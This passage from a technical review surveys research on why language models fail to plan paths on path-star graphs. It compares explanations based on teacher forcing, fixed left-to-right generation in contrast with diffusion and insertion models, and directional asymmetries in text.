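| 20 | 5 | 5 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 4.5 | 99.9 |

On the forward path, accuracy stayed close to 1/d for a graph with d arms. GPT-Mini and Mamba scored 49.8 and 48.5 per cent on the smallest graph, and 8.1 and 9.3 per cent on the ten-arm graph. The models fitted their training puzzles on every graph except the 20-arm one, so they must have memorised the first node for each of those puzzles. Training the smaller models for up to 500 passes through the data made no difference.

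The smallest graph has eight edges, which can appear in 40,320 orders. On average, each order occurred about five times in the training data. A model could therefore have solved new puzzles by memorising where the answer appears in each order, but none did.

To test for the cheat, Bachmann and Nagarajan gave the model a randomly chosen first node and checked whether it wrote out the rest of that arm. With ten arms, a random first node is wrong nine times out of ten, yet GPT-2 Large followed the arm to its end in 99.8 per cent of cases. This shows that the model had learned to follow edges, but not that edge-following prevented planning. A model that could plan would also have trained only on correct arms, and might follow a wrong one to the end too.

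The next test removed the rest of the path from training, so the model had to predict only the first node. GPT-2 Large still did no better than guessing, although removing the cheat should have helped if it had been leading the model to a bad solution. The first node is hard to learn by itself, and the cheat makes training fail by removing the signal that the later nodes would otherwise provide.

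The 20-arm graph is a poor test of the theory. The models had difficulty fitting even the training data, and GPT-Mini and Mamba scored 0.0 per cent in both directions. The figures for GPT-2 Large are also hard to reconcile, because a model that never follows an arm to its end should not get 3.5 per cent of complete paths right.

Other papers have found the same failure on the forward path. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) trained eight-layer transformers on 300,000 puzzles for 100 passes, and next-token prediction did poorly on every graph. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, which Nagarajan co-wrote, reproduced the guessing rate and the failure to learn the first node alone.

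### Reversing the answer

Bachmann and Nagarajan kept the same puzzles, models and teacher forcing, and changed only the order of the answer, so that the models wrote the path backward. Accuracy rose to between 96 and 100 per cent for all three models on every graph with up to ten arms. On the 20-arm graph, GPT-2 Large reached 99.9 per cent.

A model trained in this direction can still use the correct earlier nodes. After H and G, it finds F by looking up the parent of G. But here that easy lookup correctly solves the task, so it also works when the model generates the path on its own. Teacher forcing causes a problem only if the rule it encourages leaves out something the model will need later.

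The branching explanation predicts the same result, because every backward step has only one candidate. To separate the two explanations, an experiment has to keep the forward order and remove the shortcut that teacher forcing creates.

### Training without a teacher

Bachmann and Nagarajan did this with *teacherless training*, which replaces the correct earlier nodes with a meaningless dummy token. If # stands for the dummy token, the two objectives for the example are

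teacher forcing: log P(E | puzzle, S) + log P(F | puzzle, S, E) + log P(G | puzzle, S, E, F) + log P(H | puzzle, S, E, F, G)

teacherless: log P(E | puzzle, #) + log P(F | puzzle, # #) + log P(G | puzzle, # # #) + log P(H | puzzle, # # # #)

Training maximises these sums, averaged over all puzzles. The model still has to produce the nodes in forward order, but it can no longer find F by following an edge from E, because it does not receive E. The dummy tokens also replace the model's own output at test time, so each node depends only on the puzzle, and the model is no longer autoregressive. The technique comes from *PaSS* (2023), which used it to generate text faster by drafting several tokens at once.

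The results were mixed:

| Arms | Nodes per path | GPT-Mini | GPT-2 Large | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.0 | 98.8 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.0 | 99.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.0 | 97.8 | 0.0 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

GPT-2 Large solved four of the six shapes, GPT-Mini solved one and Mamba none. Most failures occurred because the models could not fit even the training data. These models scored below the guessing rate because they could not fall back on following an arm. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) also notes that the method did not work consistently, but counts its successes as further evidence against teacher forcing.

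On the graph with five arms and five nodes per path, GPT-2 Large first became accurate on the node just before the goal, then on the one before that, and last on the first node after the start. In the example, this order would be G, F, E. G is one lookup from the goal. Once the model can find G, it needs only one more lookup to find F, and then one more to find E. Training on the later nodes thus teaches the model the intermediate steps, which it didn't need to learn when it could use the cheat. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* reports the same order.

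The order of learning is consistent with a model that works backward internally, but it does not show what the network computes. Later work has trained models on the forward path in other ways, including multi-token prediction.

### A different problem from accumulating errors

Models fail on path-star graphs at the first choice, so the failure has little to do with errors that build up as a model writes. A model that guesses between two arms and then follows edges perfectly is right half the time, however long the path is.

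GPT-Mini behaved this way. When Bachmann and Nagarajan gave it the correct first node, its accuracy hardly fell, even on paths of 40 nodes.

A program that checks the output and backtracks can repair an occasional slip, but Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that no such program can recover a plan the model never learned. This claim is too strong for path-star graphs. If the model's guesses vary, a program could check whether the chosen arm ends at the goal and, if not, let the model try again. On a graph with d arms, this would take about d attempts.

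### From graphs to stories

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that teacher forcing also makes models worse at planning stories. In their example, Alex and Bob are friends who want to defeat an evil king. Bob attacks Alex, fails and is fatally wounded. He then reveals that he is a double agent, that the king ordered the attack, and that he failed on purpose. An author would have to plan this explanation before writing the attack.

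A model trained on the story has the attack and the confession in its context when it predicts the explanation, so it can infer the explanation without learning to plan for it. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that such a model would invent arbitrary twists and then force an explanation onto them. They did not test this, and they say it is unclear whether the failure affects ordinary text generation.

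Their only experiment outside graphs was three-digit addition. GPT-Mini learned fastest when it wrote the digits of the sum in reverse, and teacherless training helped slightly less. They took this as a hint that some form of the cheat exists in addition, but could not say exactly what it is.

*Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses small artificial tasks that are closer to creative writing. One is modelled on the joke "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers", in which the last word connects two unrelated ideas. The model memorises a graph of parents and children, and has to write two children followed by the parent they share. The natural approach is to choose the parent first. Under teacher forcing, the model can infer the parent from the two children it has been given, so it doesn't learn to choose the parent in advance and has to learn which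 children go together instead. With 100 parents and 50 children each, there are 5,000 links between parents and children but about 250,000 ordered pairs of siblings.

The effect was weaker than on path-star graphs. Next-token training still worked, but a smaller share of its answers were valid, new and different from one another. For a model with two billion parameters, adding the teacherless objective increased that share almost fivefold on two of the four tasks. Much smaller transformers gained little or nothing. When Nagarajan and colleagues tried the method on news summaries, it made the text from larger models only slightly more varied. Three of their tasks have no easy direction. In one, the model must name three nodes that are all connected to one another, so reversing the answer does not make the task easier.

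### What the network can do and what it learns

According to the branching explanation, the first node of the forward path is hard to predict because finding it takes several lookups. Bachmann and Nagarajan show that a network may fail to learn those lookups even if it is able to perform them.

The best evidence is GPT-Mini's result on the smallest graph, where it reached 49.8 per cent accuracy with teacher forcing and 99.9 per cent without it. In both cases the network had 12 layers and wrote the nodes in the same order. The input for the first choice was also almost the same, since a dummy token replaced only the start node, which was already in the prompt. The network was therefore capable of learning to find the first node in both cases, but it did so only when trained without teacher forcing.

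The success on reversed paths is weaker evidence on this question, because a model that writes H, G, F, E can find each node from the one before it and never has to trace the whole path before it writes. On the graph with two arms and 20 nodes per path, no model found the first node reliably under either objective. That failure could come from the training signal or from the network's limits. Depth alone need not be the obstacle, because Wang and colleagues construct a transformer that performs their composition task with only log₂ k + 1 layers by doubling the length of the resolved chain at each layer.

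The teacher-forcing explanation still depends on branching, because without a junction the first node would not be hard to choose. Teacher forcing explains why a model fails to learn that choice even though it has the capacity to make it. If this is right, a model that writes from left to right should be able to learn the forward path once training provides a signal for looking ahead.

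## Third view: the fixed left-to-right order is the obstacle

According to the third explanation, the forward path is hard because an autoregressive model must write it in reading order and so has to commit to the first step first. In the earlier graph, with the arms S→A→B→C→D, S→E→F→G→H and S→I→J→K→L and the goal H, the model must choose among A, E and I before it has written any later part of the route. If it could leave the first step blank, it could fill in H, then G, F and E, and the finished answer would still read S, E, F, G, H.

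Reversing the answer is a poor test of this idea because it changes the text as well as the order of writing. A discrete diffusion model allows a better test because it can produce the same text in any order.

### Training on every order at once

Most diffusion models for text use masking. Training starts from a correct sequence, draws a masking level t at random between 0 and 1, and replaces each token with a mask symbol with probability t. The network then predicts the original tokens, and its attention can draw on positions to the left and to the right. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality*, give the error for one sequence x as

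(1/t) · Σ −log P(xᵢ | the partly masked sequence)

where the sum runs over the masked positions i. Dividing by t compensates for the larger number of terms in a heavily masked sequence.

*Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best* (Kim, Shah and colleagues, 2025) shows that training a masked diffusion model is equivalent to training on every possible writing order and averaging the errors. An autoregressive model that writes four nodes learns four prediction problems, one for each position. A masked diffusion model learns 4 · 2³ = 32, because it has to predict each node for every combination of visible and hidden nodes among the other three.

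Many of the extra problems are easy. If the prompt stays visible, the work needed to find E depends on which later nodes the mask has spared:

| Visible nodes | Lookups needed to find E | Share of the training weight for E |
|---|---|---|
| F | 1 | 1/2 |
| G but not F | 2 | 1/6 |
| Neither F nor G | 3 | 1/3 |

An autoregressive model always predicts E under the conditions in the last row. A diffusion model can still use the Clever Hans cheat when the node before the masked one is visible, but its training also includes many cases where the cheat doesn't work.

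### Choosing the next token to fill in

Generation starts with every position of the answer masked. As Asano, Kozuno and colleagues (2026) explain in *Where-to-Unmask*, each step then involves choosing which position to fill and which token to put there. Standard training teaches the network only to choose the token. A separate rule determines the position, usually based on the network's confidence.

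The simplest rule picks positions at random. Another picks the position whose most likely token has the highest probability. Kim and colleagues propose the *margin* rule, which picks the position with the largest gap in probability between its two most likely tokens. Suppose that in a Sudoku puzzle the network gives one cell a 3 with probability 0.50 and a 7 with probability 0.48. It gives another cell a 2 with probability 0.45, and the next most likely digit there has probability 0.08. The highest-probability rule fills the first cell, even though 3 and 7 are almost equally likely. The margin rule fills the second cell, because its margin is 0.37 and the first cell's is only 0.02.

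The choice of rule can matter more than the size of the network. On Sudoku, Kim and colleagues raised the accuracy of a six-million-parameter diffusion model without retraining it, from 6.9 per cent with random positions to 18.5 per cent with the highest-probability rule and 89.5 per cent with the margin rule. An autoregressive model seven times as large solved 9.7 per cent of the puzzles, or 87.2 per cent when its training data showed a suitable order for filling in each one.

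In the path-star graph, a confidence rule produces the backward order without any instruction to work backward. Suppose the network has learned only to look up a single edge. It can copy H from the prompt and find G with near certainty, while A, E and I each have a probability of about 1/3 for the first position after S. The rule therefore fills in H and G first. Once G is in place, F becomes certain, and then E does.

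### Two matched models

Trainin and colleagues compared the two ways of writing on path-star graphs. Both models were 12-block transformers with about 21.5 million parameters, trained with the same optimiser and batch size. The autoregressive model could attend only to earlier positions and used next-token training and decoding. Both models trained on the prompt tokens as well as the path tokens, which greatly helps the autoregressive model.

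For each graph size, the researchers generated new puzzles throughout training, so no puzzle occurred twice, and tested the model on 20,000 others. They counted the examples a model needed before its exact-match accuracy stayed above 95 per cent for ten evaluations in a row. They repeated each experiment with 10 random seeds and stopped any run that reached 50 million examples.

Both types of model could learn the forward path, so a fixed order makes the task harder to learn but not impossible. As the number of edges grew, the number of examples needed rose rapidly for the autoregressive model and much more slowly for the diffusion model. Trainin and colleagues call the difference exponential, based on the curves they measured rather than a proof. Because of the cap, the experiments don't show how many examples the hardest cases would take. One autoregressive run with only two arms and ten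 nodes per path had not converged when it ended.

Larger autoregressive models learned from fewer examples, but the gap remained. It also remained when the researchers replaced the autoregressive transformer with Mamba, the recurrent architecture that Bachmann and Nagarajan had tested. The gap is therefore unlikely to come from too few parameters or from a peculiarity of causal attention.

### From the goal to the start

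Trainin and colleagues recorded the step at which the diffusion model filled each position across all 20,000 test graphs. The model began at the goal and moved towards the start, one node at a time, for every graph size they show.

They then built a graph in which starting from the goal does not help. In the *two-sided star*, wrong arms branch off near the start and others join the route near the goal. A small version could have these edges:

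S→J, J→A, J→B, A→M, M→C, C→K, X→K, K→T

The start is S, the goal is T, and the prompt also names M, a node in the middle of the route. Going forward from S, the model reaches J and must choose between A and B. Going backward from T, it reaches K and must choose between C and X. But only A leads into M, and only C leads out of it. The diffusion model learned to fill in M's neighbours first and then work outwards in both directions. It solved the task with the same advantage in training examples as before.

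This shows that the model had not simply learned to write from right to left. But the two-sided star still has an easy place to start, and the prompt points to it. Trainin and colleagues say it is unclear whether diffusion models would keep their advantage on problems where every starting point is ambiguous.

### Removing the advantage

Three variants of the original task give both models steps of the same difficulty:

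| Variant | What the model predicts in the example | Lookups for the hardest step |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed path | The path from H back to S | 1 |
| First choice only | E | 3 |
| Hinted path | The rest of the path, given S and E | 1 |

In each variant, the two models needed similar numbers of examples. The middle row is the most informative because the diffusion model could still attend in both directions, yet it lost its advantage when it had only one blank to fill and so no easier node to write first.

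Bachmann and Nagarajan's explanation predicts this too, because neither model receives any training on F and G. Diffusion changes both the training signal and the order of writing, so comparing a diffusion model with an ordinary autoregressive model cannot fully separate their effects.

A better way to separate them is to keep one trained diffusion model and change how it writes. Trainin and colleagues did this on graphs with two arms and 20 nodes per path by making the model fill in several nodes at once:

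| Nodes filled in per step | Average accuracy per position (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.96 |
| 2 | 99.57 |
| 4 | 75.55 |
| 8 | 35.55 |

When the network wrote eight nodes per step, its accuracy in the middle of the path fell to about 4 per cent. It had trained on every mask pattern, including those that hid the whole path, yet it could not reliably find distant nodes until it had written the ones in between. Its success therefore depends on the order in which it writes the nodes as well as on the training signal. Teacherless training, which also requires all the nodes at once, had failed on this graph shape too, although with far fewer training puzzles.

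In another test, the model had to fill in the first five positions of a ten-node path before any of the last five. It filled in the first half from left to right, then started the second half at the goal and worked mostly backward. The prompt had named the goal from the start, but during the first half the model could not write down the nodes that lead back from it.

### Learning in one jump or two

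During training, the diffusion model's accuracy jumped once, from low to nearly perfect. The autoregressive model's accuracy jumped at about the same time, then plateaued for a long time before jumping again. Trainin and colleagues interpret the shared jump as the point where both models learn to follow single edges. Following single edges is enough for a model that can start at the goal, but the autoregressive model still has to combine those steps to make its first choice.

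Accuracy at individual positions fits this account. Both models learned early to copy the start and the goal. The diffusion model then learned the remaining nodes from the end of the path backward. In the autoregressive model, all the middle nodes became correct together, as expected if they depend on choosing the right arm. The timing supports this account but does not prove it, because the researchers did not interfere with one skill to see whether the other failed.

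The two models also represented the graph differently. Trainin and colleagues took the internal vectors for the tokens in the edge list and measured how well clusters of these vectors matched each node's distance from the centre. In the autoregressive transformer, the clusters matched distance clearly through the layers, and tokens soon stopped grouping by node label. In the diffusion model, the match with distance was weak throughout, but tokens with the same label stayed grouped for longer. A model needs labels to match one edge with the next, and information about distance could help it find the right arm in advance. However, these measurements only show what information the vectors contain, and a model may not use all of it.

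Trainin and colleagues conclude that their diffusion model found an efficient shortcut rather than learning lookahead, so its success is not evidence of a greater general ability to plan ahead. Unlike the Clever Hans cheat, this shortcut gives correct answers on new puzzles. It also carries over to other problems, unless they have no easy place to start.

Trainin and colleagues also compared full-sized language models without training them on the tasks. Diffusion models did better on Sudoku and on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. Results were mixed on a trip-planning test, partly because one diffusion model, DiffusionGemma, often wrote its itinerary in a format that the scoring program could not read. The models differed in size and training, and they do not treat the comparison as evidence of cause.

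### When a free order is not enough

A masked diffusion model can choose which position to fill, but the positions themselves are fixed. This becomes a problem when paths vary in length. Patel, Sahoo and colleagues (2025), in *Insertion Language Models*, tested an alternative that starts without masks and inserts one token at a time between any two existing ones. The table gives exact-match accuracy in per cent:

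| Graphs | Left-to-right | Masked diffusion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 arms of equal length | 32.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 2 arms, varying lengths | 75.0 | 36.5 | 100.0 |
| 5 arms, varying lengths | 23.0 | 21.0 | 99.1 |

A plausible reason masked diffusion fails is that the goal's position in the answer depends on the path's length. To place H correctly, the model would already have to know how many nodes come before it. An insertion model can write H next to S and add the nodes between them later. Patel and colleagues found that their insertion model tended to start from both ends and leave the junction until late. *A Continuous-Time Markov Chain Framework for Insertion Language Models* (2026) reports that two other insertion models scored 99.3 and 95.1 per cent on the hardest graphs.

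Wang, Xiang and colleagues studied what happens when a diffusion model regains some of the left-to-right order. They divided the answer into blocks and trained several variants on graphs with five arms and five nodes per path:

| Model | Order of the blocks | Order inside a block | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | – | Left to right | About 20%, the guessing rate |
| Standard masked diffusion | – | Any | Near 100% |
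| Block diffusion | Left to right | Any | Near 100% |
| Scatter | All in parallel | Left to right | Near 100% |
| Jigsaw | Most certain block first | Left to right | Fails with blocks of four |

Jigsaw provides the clearest evidence for the third explanation. It can select the block nearest the goal, but it has to write that block's first token before the others, so it faces the same blind choice as an autoregressive model. With blocks of four tokens, it solved almost no puzzles. With blocks of two, it solved some, and with single-token blocks, which have no internal order, its accuracy was close to 100 per cent. Changing the block size also changes Jigsaw's training, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of writing order either.

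Scatter's success is harder to explain. It writes the first token of every block, then the second token of every block, and so on. With blocks of four, it should have to choose the first node of an arm before the nodes that follow, yet it solved the task at every block size tested. Wang, Xiang and colleagues suggest that information from the goal reaches the earlier positions through attention before the model fills them. If so, a model can learn the hard choice despite a partly fixed order. However, in their example of a successful run, the node just before the goal appears ahead of the two earlier ones, which Scatter's rule seems to forbid for blocks of four.

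Even the standard diffusion model was unreliable. Of eight runs that differed only in random seed, some solved the task and others stalled, apparently because they had begun to guess forward. Masking the early part of the path more often, which was meant to make training favour the backward order, sped up learning at first but led to lower final accuracy than uniform masking.

### What the order of filling in reveals

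The order in which a diffusion model fills in its answer can differ from the order of its reasoning, because the network predicts every masked token at every step and may settle on one long before or after it computes another. In the path-star graph, it is reasonable to treat the fill-in order as a record of the reasoning, because each node is one lookup from the previous one and accuracy collapses when the model has to skip ahead.

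Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Out of Order*, asked models to state an answer before the reasoning that supports it. Each of their 1,000 problems hides a few numbers in a long passage and asks for the result of a formula. When the answer had to come first, accuracy dropped from 91.8 to 29.4 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B, an autoregressive model, and from 69.0 to 57.3 per cent for LLaDA, a diffusion model. LLaDA's answer-first accuracy fell further, to 47.2 per cent, when the researchers forced it to fill in tokens from left to right, so part of its resilience came from being free to postpone the answer.

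LLaDA filled in the answer to the easiest formula after about 10 of 256 steps, and to the hardest after about 203. The late answers may reflect low confidence rather than time spent working through the hard problems, since the model got only one of the 109 hardest right. On the easiest problems it was nearly always right, even though its predictions for the text listing the hidden numbers did not become reliable until step 87. It must have found and added the numbers internally before it could write them down.

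Postponing uncertain tokens can also do harm. *The Flexibility Trap* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested diffusion models on mathematics and programming problems, with many attempts at each. A free order often did as well as left-to-right writing on a single attempt, or better, but left-to-right writing solved more problems over many attempts. Given 1,024 attempts in each order, LLaDA solved 21.3 per cent of the problems in one programming benchmark only when it wrote from left to right, and 0.6 per cent only with a free order. Under the confidence rule, the models tended to skip words such as "Therefore" and "Since", where an argument can take different directions, and to fill them in after the surrounding text had fixed the direction. Ni and colleagues argue that this reduces the variety of solutions the model tries. A path-star puzzle has only one correct path, so starting with the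 most certain node does not cause this problem.

### Can a left-to-right model reverse a list?

A stronger version of the third explanation would be that an autoregressive transformer cannot learn some reorderings, however much it trains. Alur, Hays and colleagues (2025), in *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models*, prove a result that seems to show this. Their model receives a shuffled list and a description of the shuffle, and must restore the original order.

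Let Y be a table whose d rows are the items in their original order, and let P be a *permutation matrix*, which has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. The shuffled list is PY. The input has 2d rows, first the d rows of P and then the d rows of PY. The theorem assumes:

- a decoder-only transformer, in which each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, a restriction known as a *causal mask*
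- attention layers alone, without the other processing layers of an ordinary transformer
- an output that appears inside the model, as d consecutive rows within the 2d positions of the input.

Under these assumptions, for any number of layers, any parameters and any P that changes the order, there is some Y that the model fails to restore. The theorem concerns what the network can represent, so more training would not help.

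The proof follows one item that has to move to an earlier row. Suppose the list 1, 2, 5 is shuffled into 5, 2, 1. Rows 1 to 3 of the input describe the shuffle, and rows 4 to 6 contain 5, 2 and 1. For the restored list to fit into three consecutive rows, its first item, 1, has to appear in row 4 or earlier. But 1 is only in row 6 of the input, and the causal mask prevents information in row 6 from reaching earlier rows in any layer. If the item in row 6 changed, row 4 would stay the same, so it cannot be right in both cases. Every shuffle moves at least one item to a later row, so restoring the order always requires moving an item to an earlier row.

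Either of two changes makes the task possible with only two layers. One is to remove the causal mask. When Alur and colleagues did this in an experiment with lists of ten items, the error fell from 2.5, the level of random guessing, to about 0.00015. The other is to keep the mask and add d meaningless scratch tokens after the input and a blank token at the start. In the example, the scratch tokens occupy the three rows after row 6, and all of them can draw on the complete list. The first layer copies the description of the shuffle to the rows that contain the items, and the second layer uses it to send each item to its proper scratch row. In symbols, the second layer multiplies the shuffled list, PY, by the transpose of P, which recovers the original list because PᵀPY = Y. The scratch-token solution is a construction, and the experiment did not test whether a model learns it in training.

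The impossibility result does not apply to the two-stage solution, in which the model writes 5, 2, 1 and then writes 1, 2, 5 in new positions. Each new token can depend on everything before it, just as the scratch tokens can. The result also does not rule out writing the forward path directly, because the model has read the whole puzzle before it writes the first node.

The goal comes after the edge list, so the causal mask prevents an autoregressive model from marking the edges that lead to the goal as it reads them. The model has to trace the path at later positions instead. A diffusion model can use the goal at every edge. This difference seems to matter little for path-star graphs, since when Trainin and colleagues' diffusion model had to predict only the first choice, it needed about as many examples as the autoregressive model.

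## Fourth view: text itself has a direction

The labels in a path-star graph are random, but most language models learn from text that people wrote to be read in one direction. The fourth view is that this text gives models a preferred direction.

### A small gap in every language

Claude Shannon compared the two directions in 1951. People found it much harder to guess the previous letter of a text than the next one, yet their scores were only slightly worse. Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler made the same comparison by training pairs of identical language models on the same text. In each pair, a *left-to-right* model predicted every token from the ones before it, and a *right-to-left* model predicted it from the ones after.

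They compared the models by their *loss*, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability a model gives the correct token. Loss is measured in nats, and one bit is about 0.69 nats. *Perplexity* is e raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 18 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 18 equally likely tokens.

For models with 405 million parameters and a context of 256 tokens, Papadopoulos and colleagues report these losses, which correspond to the perplexities shown:

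| Language | Loss, left-to-right | Loss, right-to-left | Perplexity, left-to-right | Perplexity, right-to-left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.880 | 2.902 | 17.8 | 18.2 |
| French | 2.788 | 2.862 | 16.2 | 17.5 |

The right-to-left loss is 0.76 per cent higher in English and 2.65 per cent higher in French, which makes perplexity about 2 and 8 per cent higher.

The gap is small, but it appeared in all eleven languages tested, and in older recurrent networks as well as transformers. Four pairs of training runs in Greek gave a gap of 2.46 ± 0.18 per cent, so random variation between runs is an unlikely cause. The gap also widened as the context grew from 16 to 512 tokens. But the smallest English model, with five million parameters, did slightly better from right to left. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the advantage comes from connections between distant parts of a text, which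 models cannot use if they are small or have short contexts.

Luo and colleagues objected that earlier comparisons had changed more than the direction, such as by building a new token vocabulary from reversed text. Papadopoulos and colleagues had done this only as a check, and it made almost no difference. When Luo and colleagues trained 27 GPT-2 models on neuroscience papers under stricter conditions, the left-to-right models still had slightly lower perplexity, and the gap again widened with model size. Putting the tokens in a fixed scrambled order raised perplexity far more than reversing them did, so keeping related words close together seems to matter much more than reading direction.

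Earlier training can also make a model better at predicting text in one direction. *Reverse Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024) continued training a model already trained on ordinary text, and the model's loss stayed higher on reversed text than on forward text.

### Easy to compute, hard to undo

Papadopoulos and colleagues explain the gap through operations that are easy to carry out and hard to undo. Multiplying 59 by 73 to get 4,307 takes four single-digit products and some addition. Recovering the factors by trial division means testing 16 primes, from 2 to 53, before reaching 59. With four-digit factors, multiplication takes 16 single-digit products, but trial division may require testing up to 1,229 primes. Faster methods exist, but mathematicians still believe that factoring large numbers is hard. No one has proved that it is NP-hard, although Zhang and colleagues describe it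 that way.

To test the idea, Papadopoulos and colleagues trained models on 100 million strings that each gave two primes below 100,000, the smaller one first, and then their product. The table compares the models' losses, in nats, with the lowest loss that any predictor could reach:

| | Smaller prime | Larger prime | Product | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right, minimum | 8.98 | 8.67 | 0 | 17.6 |
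| Left-to-right, model | 8.98 | 8.67 | 4.55 | 22.2 |
| Right-to-left, minimum | 0 | 0 | 17.64 | 17.6 |
| Right-to-left, model | 0.02 | 8.41 | 21.56 | 30.0 |

The minimum total loss is the same in both directions, as the chain rule requires. The left-to-right model predicted the primes as well as possible and learned to multiply imperfectly. The right-to-left model had to start with the product, which then reduced its loss on the larger prime by only 0.57 nats, less than one bit. Once it had the larger prime, it could divide to find the smaller one, with a loss of only 0.02 nats.

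Ordinary text contains few factoring problems, so Papadopoulos and colleagues also looked for a milder form of the same effect. Let x₁ to x₄ be bits, and let 1 + 1 = 0. Suppose a text gives these four bits and then four more:

y₁ = x₁, y₂ = x₁ + x₂, y₃ = x₂ + x₃, y₄ = x₃ + x₄

Each new bit depends on at most two of the old ones. The reverse rules are longer:

x₁ = y₁, x₂ = y₁ + y₂, x₃ = y₁ + y₂ + y₃, x₄ = y₁ + y₂ + y₃ + y₄

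A rule in which each output depends on few inputs is *sparse*, and the inverse of a sparse rule is usually less sparse. In this example, a right-to-left model must first predict x₄, which depends on all four y bits. After that, x₃ is x₄ + y₄, and the other bits are equally easy. As in the path-star graph, the first token of the answer is the hardest to predict.

In experiments with 25-bit strings, models learned sparser rules more easily. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that languages evolved to favour sparse rules in the forward direction because speakers can only teach one another changes that are simple enough to learn. They tested parts of this idea on artificial languages but have no direct evidence for it in real ones.

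### Equal entropy, unequal learning

Sahasrabudhe (2025), in *Reversal Invariance*, argues that the training objective does not depend on the direction of the text. The central theorem is that for every model of a body of text, a matching model has the same loss on the reversed text. The matching model uses relabelled tokens and, where necessary, flipped positions. Sahasrabudhe therefore predicts that training on normal and reversed text should produce indistinguishable learning curves.

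This prediction does not follow, because the proof also reverses the causal mask. For the text a, b, c, a left-to-right model predicts a, then b from a, then c from a and b. If both the text and the mask are reversed, the network reads c, b, a from right to left and makes the same three predictions. An ordinary network trained on the reversed text predicts c, then b from c, then a from b and c. These are different predictions, and one set can be harder to learn than the other.

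The objective has no built-in preference for either direction, and the lowest possible loss is the same in both. Sahasrabudhe adds that text can still differ statistically from its reversal. In English, for example, q is usually followed by u. The proposed measure of this difference, the *time-reversal divergence*, compares the probability of a sequence with that of its reversal. But this difference need not make either direction harder. The sequence 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3 is easy to tell apart from 3, 2, 1, 3, 2, 1, but both are equally easy to continue.

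*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) shows how two directions can have equal entropy and still differ in difficulty. Entropy is the average loss of a perfect predictor with unlimited computing power. The paper replaces it with *time-bounded entropy*, the average loss of the best predictor that runs within a time limit. The best predictor is the one with the smallest sum of program length and loss.

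Let X be a random string of n bits, and let Y = f(X), where f is a *one-way permutation*. Such a function pairs every n-bit string with exactly one other string or itself, is easy to compute, and is hard to undo. With unlimited computing power, both orders cost n bits, because either string determines the other. If the predictor has to run in polynomial time, then

H(Y) + H(X | Y) > H(X) + H(Y | X) + ω(log n)

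where each H is a time-bounded entropy and ω(log n) is an amount that grows faster than any multiple of log n. The theorem assumes that one-way permutations exist, which nobody has proved.

The experiments do not depend on that assumption. One used Rule 30, which updates each cell in a row of zeros and ones based on its own value and those of its two neighbours. A transformer learned to predict the row after eight updates as well as theoretically possible. When it had to recover the starting row from the final one, its loss stayed above the theoretical minimum.

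A second experiment used chess games. Some models read the moves and then the final position, while others read the final position first and then predicted the moves. The second order led to a higher loss, but by the paper's measure the models also learned more structure from it. With little computing power, the two orders gave similar results. The models had probably learned only surface patterns at that stage, which fits the finding that the smallest language models show little or no difference between directions.

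### Random mappings

Language and multiplication both contain structure that could favour one direction. Sahasrabudhe (2025), in *Directional Optimization Asymmetry in Transformers*, removed that structure by pairing random strings of eight letters and digits. Each string B had K partners A, and each A had only one B. A model predicting B from A can therefore reach a loss of zero. When it predicts A from B, all K partners are equally likely, so the lowest possible loss is log K, or 1.61 nats for K = 5.

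Subtracting this minimum leaves the *excess loss*, which should reflect how well the model learned rather than how uncertain the answer is. The models wrote both kinds of answer from left to right, so the experiment reversed the question and the answer rather than the order of the tokens. A small GPT-2 model trained from scratch on 40,000 pairs gave these losses, in nats:

| K | A to B, excess | B to A, total | B to A, minimum | B to A, excess | Gap in excess loss |
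|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.60 | 3.60 | 0 | 3.60 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 3.68 | 1.61 | 2.07 | 1.16 |
| 8 | 0.67 | 3.65 | 2.08 | 1.57 | 0.90 |

A simpler network without attention, which predicted all eight characters at once, had gaps of only 0.22 nats at K = 5 and 0.11 at K = 8. Sahasrabudhe attributes the transformer's larger gap to its architecture or the way it learns.

Another possible explanation for the gap is that the two directions require different amounts of memorising. A model that goes from B to A has to reproduce 40,000 different strings for every K, and its total loss hardly changes. For a model that goes from A to B, the number of strings falls as K increases, from 40,000 to 8,000 at K = 5 and then to 5,000, and the total loss falls with it.

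The excess figures may also be wrong. The minimum of log K applies to a whole string, but the reported losses look like averages per token. Guessing all eight characters would give a total loss of 8 ln 36, or about 28.7 nats, while the highest loss in the paper is 5.06. If the reported losses are averages, subtracting log K removes too much, and the true gap is larger.

Sahasrabudhe measured only the training loss, after 20 passes through the data, so the gap might have narrowed with more training. The gap also nearly disappeared when GPT-2 started from weights pretrained on ordinary text. At K = 5 it was 0.06 nats, and at K = 8 the direction from B to A had the lower excess loss. Because the gap depends so much on the starting weights, it is weak evidence for a fixed limit of the architecture.

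### When right-to-left models do better

A direction with a higher loss can still be more useful. Zhang and colleagues trained models with two and eight billion parameters on 350 billion tokens, in both directions, and tested them on multiple-choice questions. The right-to-left models had a loss 2.1 to 2.4 per cent higher, yet they did better on four of eleven tests, in all three pairs of models. These are some of the results for the largest pair, in per cent correct:

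| Test | Left-to-right | Right-to-left |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 24.97 | 31.70 |
| CommonsenseQA | 39.15 | 44.96 |
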